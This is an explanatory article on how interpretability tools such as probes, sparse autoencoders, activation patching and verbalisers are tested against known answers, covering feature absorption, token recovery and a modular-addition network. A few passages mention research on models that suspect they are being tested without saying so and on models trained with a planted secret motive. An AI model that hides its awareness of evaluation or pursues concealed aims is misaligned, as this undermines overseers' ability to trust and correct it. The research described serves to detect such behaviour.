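# Testing interpretability tools on trained models where the answer is already known

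## What counts as a known answer when testing an interpretability tool?

Interpretability is the study of which properties of an input a neural network represents internally and what steps it uses to turn them into an output. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it.

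Researchers have built various tools to narrow that gap. A tool's output might indicate that one internal unit of a language model tracks words beginning with S, or that the model suspects it is in a safety test. Researchers usually have nothing to check these claims about the model's internals against.

In a post titled *The Ground Truth Problem*, interpretability researcher Jessica Rumbelow named the difficulty of checking whether an explanation of a network is correct. Suppose one method indicates that a network recognises cats by their ears and whiskers, and another indicates that it uses eyes and tails. Both explanations are easy to understand and sound sensible, but that doesn't show which is right. The weights determine the network's behaviour exactly, so in principle they contain the answer, but people can't read them. Sanity checks only rule out obviously bad methods. Rumbelow suggested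 testing methods on a small model that people already understand completely.

A known answer, which most of the literature calls ground truth, is a fact about what a model represents or computes that someone can establish without the tool under test. A checking procedure deserves trust only if it separates true accounts of a model from false ones in practice, but nobody has the true account for the models people care about. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes the same obstacle for methods that search for a model's internal algorithm.

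### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that predict the next piece of a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The word " short", with its leading space, can be a single token, while the surname Dursley may be split into "D", "urs" and "ley". The model has a table with one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and it looks up the row for each token it receives. In GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, an embedding has 768 numbers.

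The embedding then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds both results to the vector it received. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write this as

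h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the vector for one token after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of attention and f(l) that of the feed-forward part. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model holds at one layer and one token position.

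A feature is a property that activations encode. For the token "dog", features might include "animal" and "pet". Many researchers think that models store most features as directions, so that an activation extends further along the "animal" direction when that property is present. Models seem to have far more features than an activation has numbers, so the directions have to overlap slightly. As a result, a single number rarely represents a single feature.

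A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out one task. Rai and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Mr Dursley" and later repeats "Mr D". One attention head records, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". A head in a later layer uses that record to raise the probability of "urs" as the next token.

### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to labeled activations. For example, a researcher can label the activations for thousands of tokens by whether each token begins with S, then fit a probe to find a direction that separates the two groups. High accuracy on new tokens shows that this information can be read from the activations.

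A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For an activation a, it computes

f = σ(W_enc·a + b_enc) and then â = W_dec·f + b_dec

where σ sets negative values to zero, f lists how active each dictionary entry is, and â is the reconstruction. Training rewards a close match between â and a, and penalises having many active entries. Each entry is called a latent. To find out what a latent tracks, a person or another model looks at the texts that activate it most. One latent might be active on "short" and "SHORT" and on almost nothing else.

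In activation patching, a researcher experiments on a model as it runs. For example, the researcher gives the model "The capital of Italy is" and replaces one activation with the corresponding one from "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation affects the answer. Ablation is a related method in which the researcher removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero.

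Circuit discovery automates such experiments over the whole network. For example, a model should complete "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Ann". A discovery program scores the connections between components and keeps those that seem to matter for the completion. Researchers usually judge the result by its faithfulness, which is how well the model preserves its output when they replace the signals on all the other connections.

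A verbaliser is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. One design, the activation oracle, answers a question about an activation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used this design to ask whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. Another design, the natural-language autoencoder, describes the activation without being given a question, and is rewarded in training for descriptions from which a second network can rebuild the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending "had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the next line with "rabbit".

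### Four kinds of known answer

A tester may know what information the input contains, how the model encodes it, which algorithm uses it, or whether that information causes the output. The first is by far the easiest to know, but knowing it does not establish the other three.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) had Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, name the first letter of single tokens. For example, the token " short" begins with S, which we know from its spelling without examining the model's internals. The model can also spell the word, and a probe on its activations classifies it correctly.

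In an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect detector, is 0.81. But latent 6510 does not activate on " short"; latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates instead. The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction (1 would mean parallel, 0 unrelated). This is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but the activation is about five times as large, so latent 1085 adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. A tester who knew only the spelling could have counted latent 6510's inactivity as a miss, and could not have found out where the information had gone.

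To find out which latents caused the model's answer, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how strongly the model still favoured the correct letter over the others. Latent 1085 had a much larger effect than any other. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect almost disappeared. So the latent affected the answer mainly through the part of it that points towards "starts with S".

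Even then, the algorithm is still unknown. These ablations do not show which attention heads carry the letter from the word to the position where the model answers, or whether the model retrieves each word's first letter separately or uses a more general spelling routine.

A probe can decode information that doesn't affect a model's predictions, and the reverse can also happen. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions that show objects, but patching those positions didn't change the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the same kind of position flipped predictions, although probes recovered little about the count. A probe can therefore recover information about the input perfectly without showing whether the model uses it.

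Causal evidence also has limits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance (changing this component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component does). When researchers ablate an attention head, later components partly make up for the loss, so the measured effect reflects both the head's contribution and this compensation. Patching can also create an effect that doesn't occur when the model runs normally. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the patched direction combined a part that correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output and a normally dormant part that was connected to the output. The patch moved a signal from the first part to the second, which changed the answer by a route the model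 had not been using.

Algorithms are the hardest of the four to establish as known answers, because several can fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studies a tiny network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An exhaustive search produced 56 candidate formulas, four of which mapped validly onto the network's internals. If a network this small has four valid interpretations, a test that accepts only one may fail a tool for finding another. This is a practical example of "interpretation vs. truth", which Barez and colleagues list among the field's open problems.

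### Independence from other tools

An answer is independently known if it would stay the same even if the tool being tested and every tool that shares its assumptions were broken. Examples include the spelling of a word, the result of a sum, the source code of a program that someone has turned into a network, and a researcher's record of what they trained into a model. Another is the measured rate at which a model makes a mistake before and after a change to its prompt.

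Labels from another interpretability tool don't count as a known answer. Two tools may agree because they share an error, and when they disagree, the tester has the same problem as in Rumbelow's example of the ears and tails. Human analysis of circuits has the same weakness, since people find circuits with patching and similar tools. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) scored automated methods against circuits from earlier publications, but cautions that this "ground-truth" is "not 100% reliable" because those circuits probably include unnecessary connections and lack important ones.

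*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses published circuits only as reference points. It compares pairs of equally large circuits by how often each gives the same answers as the full model on unseen prompts. Across four tasks and four discovery methods, a standard faithfulness score ranked the circuit with worse agreement higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Agreement is itself only a partial measure, because two circuits can give the same answers by different means. Still, the result is a reason not to label a circuit correct because its faithfulness score is high.

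Fluent explanations need the same caution. A natural-language autoencoder's reconstruction score measures how well a second network can rebuild the activation from a description, and a description can score well even if it contains false statements. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the description quotes a phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the text. A reader can catch that error by checking the text, but would have nothing to check an equally false statement about the model's reasoning against.

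### Where known answers exist

Five settings supply answers that meet the condition, and they differ in which of the four kinds of fact they supply.

| Setting | Example | What the tester knows | How the tester knows it | How the structure arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural components | The first letter of " short" | Input information; at the embedding layer, the encoding too | Spelling, arithmetic, reference works, the model's own embedding table | Ordinary training |
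| Compiled models | A network that reverses a list | Algorithm, encoding and cause | The program behind the weights | A compiler wrote the weights |
| Planted features | Four chosen directions in synthetic activations | Encoding | The experimenter's record of the directions | The experimenter inserted it |
| Planted behaviours | A model with a secret motive | The behaviour or aim, and the training behind it | The experimenter's training data | Extra training for the purpose |
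| Natural behaviours checked by experiment | A coding mistake that disappears after a change of names | Which change to the prompt alters the behaviour | Repeated sampling with and without the change | Ordinary training |

More is known about the embedding layer than about most natural components. As *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* explains, the activation that enters the first layer of GPT-2 small is the token's embedding plus a vector for its position. A researcher can therefore generate every input an SAE at that point could receive by adding every combination of the two. Deeper in the network, the text still determines what information the input contains, but researchers can no longer inspect its encoding this way.

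Compiled models offer the most complete known answer, but their weights are unlike those that training produces. Gupta and colleagues built an intermediate kind of model by training networks with a penalty that pushed them to follow a circuit chosen in advance.

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, the known answer is what the model does. *Pando* (2026), a test suite for interpretability methods, trains models to make decisions according to a decision tree that the experimenter knows. The tree gives the right decision for each case, but not where in the network the model makes it.

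Experiments on natural behaviour also reveal only how a model's outputs respond to its inputs. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. They use such measured outcomes as labels, rather than an AI investigator's written explanations of them, because many of those explanations are probably partly wrong. They also bar the tools under test from changing the prompt or the activations, because a tool that could do so could rerun the experiment.

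None of the five settings shows how a model encodes an aim or a suspicion that arose in ordinary training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had this problem when measuring how often Claude models suspect they are being tested without saying so. They could not check the readings against the truth because a model's beliefs cannot be observed. Instead, they compared test transcripts with real use, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The readings changed in the expected direction both times, which supports the measure on average but does not verify any single reading.

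## What can be checked against the tokens themselves?

A prompt's tokens are the easiest known answer to obtain because anyone can read them. Their encoding at the embedding layer is also known.

### Every possible input at layer 0

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Since its activation at layer 0, before any attention, is one token vector plus one position vector, texts of up to 128 tokens give

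50,257 × 128 = 6,432,896

possible activations. A tester can pass all of them through an SAE and see every input that activates a given latent. At deeper layers, an activation depends on all the preceding text, so the tester can only look at a sample.

A perfect decomposition also exists at this point. A dictionary with one entry for each token and one for each position would have 50,385 entries, and adding two of them would rebuild any activation exactly. In a project that lasted a few days, two researchers examined an SAE with 24,576 latents, fewer than half as many. Many tokens therefore had to share a latent.

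To find latents that follow position, the researchers averaged each latent's activation over all tokens, separately for each position, and took the highest average as its score:

score(i) = max over positions p of [ mean over tokens t of f_i(t, p) ]

where f_i(t, p) is the activation of latent i for token t at position p. The scores dropped off quickly, leaving about 50 positional latents. Each responded to a range of neighbouring positions, with a peak somewhere in the range. The vectors for adjacent positions in GPT-2 small point in almost the same direction, so a separate latent for every position would have added little accuracy.

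For latents that follow tokens, the researchers averaged over positions instead. In plots for single tokens, some latents stayed active at a steady level at every position, while others were weaker and active only at some positions. The SAE had therefore largely separated the two sources of the activation, which is the correct structure. This evidence comes from plots of individual tokens, so it is weaker than a count over all the latents would be.

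In the same setting, the SAE failed on long texts. It was trained on 128-token texts, but GPT-2 small accepts longer ones. Beyond position 128, the SAE's reconstructions were worse than random vectors of similar length. Positional latents that normally marked early positions became active at late ones, and token latents became unreliable too. One latent that responded to arrows such as "->" also became active on the token "leep" late in a text. This error is obvious from the token itself, but a tester who had used only short texts would have had no reason to doubt the arrow label.

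The SAE had never received the later position vectors in training, so it had not learned to separate them from everything else. This failure may matter less for newer models, most of which don't add a learned vector for each position. SAEs for Pythia, a family of open models that encodes position differently, don't seem to have the problem.

### Latents that follow a single token

At deeper layers nobody can list every input, but a tester can still check whether a latent responds to one particular word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million latents from six models for such cases. For each latent they took the 20 tokens that activated it most. With v₁ and v₂ as the two highest activations, they required

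(v₁ − v₂) / v₁ ≥ 0.3

so that the top token clearly stood out. At least 60% of the 20 had to be variants of the same word, and the token had to be a complete word. In GPT-2 small, 364 latents across all twelve layers passed, 91% of them at layer 0. Without the complete-word condition, the total would have been 4,227.

These latents can also be used to check automatic explanations. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents, has a language model describe what each one responds to. The description contained the top token for 64% of the single-token latents, compared with 8% of the others. Some descriptions of the remaining 36% may be correct without quoting the token.

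Even when a latent matches a word, the model may not use it. To test whether it does, Cho and colleagues selected latents whose decoder direction lay much closer to one token's embedding than to any other. They subtracted each latent's contribution from the activation and measured the change in the token's logit, the model's score for a token before it converts scores into probabilities. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven pairings of a model with a set of SAEs, the logit fell more than when they removed a random latent of similar strength.

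Removing a direction that resembles a token's embedding could lower the token's score whatever the latent's role, so the selection alone might explain this result. To test this, the researchers repeated the comparison with other latents that resembled embeddings to a similar degree. The single-token latents still had a larger effect in eight of the nine layers they checked.

How much a latent affects the model also depends on the SAE's training. On two Gemma models, Cho and colleagues compared 627 pairs of latents that followed the same token in two different sets of SAEs. Removing a latent from the BatchTopK set disrupted later layers more than removing its counterpart from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set. The two sets use different rules for deciding which latents are active. But in a smaller comparison of 142 latents, where the researchers changed only that rule, the difference went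 the other way, so something else in the training must be responsible. Both sets had correctly found a latent for each token, and a tester who checked only that would have missed the difference in their effects on the model.

Even the count of such latents can depend on the detector. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an earlier version of this work, reported that these latents were about 46 times as common at layer 0 in Gemma Scope as in Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Llama models. The later version notes that a conversion had altered the activation values of Llama Scope's SAEs, so a search based on activations could find almost none. When the researchers searched by decoder direction instead, they found 2,872 in the SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, and each was active on its expected token at least once in the test text.

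In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) treat token latents as a problem to remove. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common tokens. That is far more than the 364 above, although both studies used SAEs from the same series. The count of 364 covers only latents dominated by one complete word, whereas the higher estimate includes latents that several tokens share.

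Their explanation is that the training data are very uneven. Some short token sequences occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary one, so an SAE reduces its average error most by memorising them. The remedy uses the known token directly. Dooms and Wilhelm add a table with one vector per token, so that the reconstruction becomes

â = W_dec·f + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

where t is the current token. Each vector in the table starts out as the activation that the model produces for that token without any other text. The latents then only have to encode what the context adds.

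At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, this gave equally good reconstructions with about 25% fewer active latents, and single tokens strongly activated fewer than 5% of the latents. The table also helped on Pythia 1.4B, although the researchers had the resources for only a short training run. They rated 20 latents by hand on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). For one type of SAE, the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 with the table. Twenty latents are too few to establish much, and the researchers call the ratings preliminary.

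Token latents can make an SAE look better than it is. A latent for one word is easy to label, and the label is easy to confirm, but the latent only repeats what is already visible in the prompt.

### The first-letter test

A language model isn't given the letters inside a token such as " short", so it can learn that the word starts with S only through training. The first-letter test therefore checks something the model had to learn, and every token in the vocabulary has a label.

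Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". They took the activation at the position of "dog", trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, and tested the probes on the other 20%. They then examined Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. One latent, or at most a few, usually matched the probe clearly better than the rest.

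In their ablations, the measure of how strongly the model favoured the correct letter was

m = g[y] − (1/25) · Σ g[l], summed over the 25 letters l other than y

where g is the model's logit for a letter and y is the correct letter. Before each experiment they added the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activation, so that inserting the SAE did not itself change the model's output.

No SAE matched the probes' F1 scores. SAEs with few active latents per token tended to miss many words but raise few false alarms, and SAEs with many active latents did the reverse. On average, F1 was highest with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the network and about 50 to 100 in the second half. But the best number varied by letter, and the sparsest SAEs did best for rare letters such as Z.

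A probe learns from the labels and an SAE doesn't, but Chanin and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because they chose latents that looked like first-letter detectors. If the texts that most strongly activate a latent all contain words beginning with S, a researcher will label it "starts with S". The test measures how often that label is wrong.

Much of the shortfall came from cases like that of " short", where latent 1085 carries the letter in place of latent 6510.

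Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. The SAE has a general latent for "starts with S" and a specific one for "short". Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can build the letter into the decoder direction of the "short" latent. The general latent then doesn't need to activate on "short", and its encoder learns not to. The reconstruction stays accurate, but the general latent now misses "short", and its most active examples don't reveal this exception.

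Feature splitting is less harmful than absorption. At layer 0, one SAE had a latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". A researcher could label both correctly. To separate splitting from absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained probes on one latent, then two, and so on. If an extra latent raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split.

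They then looked for tokens on which all of a letter's split latents were inactive, even though the probe classified the token correctly. They counted a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the answer met two conditions: a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025, and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent. The absorption rate is

absorption rate = number of absorbed tokens / number of tokens the probe correctly identified

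The similarity condition is very weak. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.021. About one random direction in nine would pass. The effect condition is much stricter. In a typical case of absorption, one latent has an effect above 6 and all the others are well below 0.5, so any cutoff between 0.5 and 3 gives similar results.

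The metric probably misses some absorption because it doesn't count cases where two latents absorb a letter together, or where the general latent is only weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17. By about layer 18, attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so changes at the original word have almost no effect.

Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, although researchers add latents and enforce sparsity in the hope of making each latent easier to interpret. No combination of width and sparsity eliminated absorption.

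The test has since become a standard measure for new SAE designs. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses it with the original thresholds to score SAEs that learn hierarchies of features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) replaces single directions with small groups of directions and reports less absorption on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. In its tests on families of related concepts in GPT-2, absorption also fell, but reconstruction became less accurate.

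### The real model came before the toy model

Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in a trained model before they developed the toy model and proof that appear in their published paper. In the first version, from September 2024, they report absorption in Gemma 2 2B, suspect that the sparsity penalty causes it, and suggest a toy model as future work. They also point out that existing toy models did not predict absorption, because the features in those models rarely occurred together.

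A follow-up post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, tested the suspected cause on features the experimenters controlled. The version presented at NeurIPS 2025 includes this work, and in its abstract Chanin and colleagues attribute absorption to optimising for sparsity.

The toy model has four features, which are perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. The SAE has four latents, enough to give each feature its own. Feature 0 stands for "starts with S" and can occur alone. Feature 1 stands for "short" and occurs only with feature 0. The other two are independent. Training produced the same pattern found in Gemma. The decoder direction for feature 1 also contained feature 0, and the encoder for feature 0 contained a negative amount of feature 1, so the latent for feature 0 switched off when feature 1 was present.

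When the strength of feature 0 varied a little from case to case, the SAE behaved like this:

| True strength of feature 0 | True strength of feature 1 | Latent for feature 0 | Latent for feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

In the last three rows, feature 0 is strongly present, but its latent is weak or inactive. Partial absorption like this also appeared when feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases.

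The proof explains why training favours this arrangement. Let f₁ be the general feature and f₂ the specific one, both of length 1 and at right angles, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The latents use these directions:

encoder: e₁ = f₁ − δf₂ and e₂ = f₂

decoder: d₁ = f₁ and d₂ = f₂ + δf₁

If only f₁ is present, the general latent has activation 1 and the specific one 0, whatever δ is. If both are present, the general latent has activation 1 − δ and the specific one 1. The reconstruction is then

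(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is exactly right for every δ. The reconstruction error therefore gives training no reason to avoid absorption. The sparsity penalty is the average sum of the activations:

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only f₁ is. As long as the two sometimes occur together, the penalty keeps falling as δ rises, and is lowest at full absorption.

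In this construction, the decoder direction d₂ gets longer as δ rises. The result still holds if that length is fixed at 1, as it is in many SAEs. At full absorption, the specific latent would then need an activation of √2, about 1.41, which still incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two activations of 1. However, the proof compares solutions within one family and doesn't show that training always finds the best of them. Absorption can also occur without a sparsity penalty. In a toy model with 12 features, an SAE that kept a fixed number of latents active also showed absorption, because absorption freed a place for another latent.

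According to the equations, absorption requires e₁ and d₁ to differ, so a tied SAE, which must use the same directions in its encoder and decoder, should avoid it. In the toy model, tied SAEs did seem to prevent absorption. But when the same group trained some on Gemma 2 2B, they still saw absorption or something very similar. In *Broken Latents*, they returned to the toy model and found that tied SAEs fail there too when they have fewer latents than there are features, which is probably closer to the situation in a language model.

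In this case, the researchers found the failure, and then the weakness of the remedy, by testing on the natural component. Tests on the planted features had missed both. The researchers still needed the toy model to identify the cause, because it was the only place they could control how often features occurred together.

### How much of the result depends on the probe?

The labels in the first-letter test come from spelling, but the "starts with S" direction comes from a probe. A probe is an interpretability tool too and, like an SAE, it assumes that a feature is a direction. If the model encodes first letters in some other way, the probe's direction could be a poor standard for judging an SAE.

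The spelling alone shows that latent 6510 misses " short", so the most important observation doesn't depend on the probe's direction. Chanin and colleagues initially used that direction to choose a latent to examine, but a different selection method gave nearly identical results. That method also learned from the spelling labels but didn't compare directions.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples and measures how well it matches the set of inputs that activate a latent. Under this definition, "starts with S" is the set of all tokens with that spelling, and defining it requires no direction. The paper also proves that a single latent of the simplest kind can match a set exactly only if a flat boundary separates the set from everything else. Some concepts fail this condition, and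 no training could make such a latent match them perfectly. The probe also uses a flat boundary, so when it classifies " short" correctly and latent 6510 doesn't, the miss isn't due to the lack of a suitable boundary for that word.

The claim that latent 1085 carries the letter depends more on the probe, because the evidence for it comes from an ablation that kept the part of the latent along the probe's direction. The probe defined that part, but the model's output confirmed that it mattered. If the probe's direction had only correlated with the letter and had no effect on the answer, this ablation should have done nearly as much harm as removing the whole latent.

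The absorption rate depends most on the probe, which determines which tokens are counted, the similarity condition and the denominator. Tokens that the probe misclassifies are excluded. Chanin and colleagues also describe a version that works at every layer by replacing the ablation with a measure of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. This version would take less compute, but it would remove the only part of the metric that checks the direction against the model's behaviour. The evidence that absorption exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

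### Recovering the tokens from deeper layers

At layer 0, we can identify a token by looking up its vector in the embedding table. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different texts almost never produce the same activation, even after a series of attention and feed-forward layers.

The proof concerns the distance between the last-token activations of two different prompts. For a fixed pair of prompts, this distance depends only on the model's weights. The operations in a standard transformer are real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness. The squared distance is therefore either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The researchers show how to choose weights that give the two prompts different activations, which rules out the first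 possibility. Random starting weights have probability zero of landing on a set with no volume, and gradient descent doesn't move them onto it.

The theorem has exceptions. For example, a model can't distinguish two tokens if someone gives them exactly the same embedding. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found no two with the same activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two activations was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last, far above their threshold of 0.000001 for a match. They also took ten prompts that were unusually hard to tell apart, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and again found no matching activations.

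The researchers turned the result into a method for recovering text, called SIPIT. In these models, an activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so SIPIT can recover the tokens in order. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first activation, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. In a test on GPT-2 small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long.

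Other search methods make more mistakes. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) searched with continuous vectors and chose an actual token only at the end of each search. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2 small. A longer search with 10,000 candidates per token instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others. SIPIT made no errors on 100 prompts of the same kind, so the failures came from the search and not from missing information.

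A researcher can also confirm recovered text without the original prompt, which is unusual for an interpretability result. Słowikowski and Majewski ran the model on the recovered tokens and compared the new activations with the original ones. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated difference was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong recoveries than for correct ones.

These results make token identity a known answer at every layer. If a tool fails to identify a token from the activations, the reason can't be that the model has lost the information. Nikolaou and colleagues make this point about failed probes. The same holds for the token's first letter, since the token determines its spelling.

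But the theorem also holds for a model with random weights, so information can be recoverable even though no part of the network has learned to use it. The first-letter test gives an example in a trained model, Gemma 2 2B. After about layer 18, the answer no longer depends much on the activation at the original word, but the theorem implies that the word can still be recovered from that activation. A tool that reports the word there would be right about the input, but wrong if it implied that the answer still depended on the word at that position.

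Tests against the tokens are therefore good at exposing failures. The arrow latent that responds to "leep" and the S latent that misses " short" are clear errors, and there is no reason to expect an SAE to be more reliable on features that nobody can check. A correct answer is less informative, because everything the tester asks about is visible in the prompt or follows from it, whereas a hidden aim might leave no trace there. Suppose a verbaliser receives the activation at " short" and answers that the word begins with S. It may have read the letter from the activation, or it may have recovered the word and spelled it using its own knowledge of English, and the answer would be the same either way.

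## How well does arithmetic supply a known answer?

The answer to "26 + 68 =" is not in the prompt, so a model that writes "94" must have calculated or memorised it. Anyone can check the sum, and a tester can generate a case from any pair of numbers. Arithmetic also raises the question of what steps lead from the input to the output, which spelling mostly left aside. Researchers have the fullest account of those steps for a small network that only does modular addition.

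### Modular addition

Addition modulo p gives the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. If p is 7, then 5 + 4 gives 2, because dividing 9 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Its input was the two numbers and an equals sign, and at the equals sign it scored each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs and tested it on the rest. The network quickly memorised its training pairs but failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100%. This late jump, called grokking, means that the network had learned a rule that works beyond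 its training pairs.

The rule treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The network then works as follows.

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention and feed-forward parts combine the two points into the point for the sum:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

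   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

4. The network adds up these values over a few frequencies:

   score(c) = Σ over k of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

Each cosine equals 1, its maximum, when c is the right answer. Adding p to a number turns its angle by a whole number of full circles, so the network doesn't need a separate step to compute the remainder.

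With p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the scores are:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the correct answer a score of 1 and its neighbours a score of 0.62. Frequency 2 arranges the numbers in a different order around the circle, so 1 and 3 are no longer next to 2. When the network adds the two frequencies, the correct answer's lead grows from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding frequencies matters much more when p = 113, because at any single frequency the closest wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998.

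### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence. They started with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, the embedding table substantially contained only six, and the rest of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention patterns, feed-forward neurons and final scores were also periodic.

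They then examined the weights that turn the 512 neurons' activations into scores. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, were enough to reproduce these weights with an error below 0.55%. As step 3 requires, the activations along those directions followed cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

The third line of evidence came from single neurons. Step 2 multiplies waves in a by waves in b, so a neuron that takes part in it should look like a degree-two polynomial in sines and cosines. For 433 of the 512 neurons, such a polynomial at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

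Finally, they intervened on the network by replacing the 433 neurons with their polynomials, which increased the loss, the measure of error in training, by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly hurt performance, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

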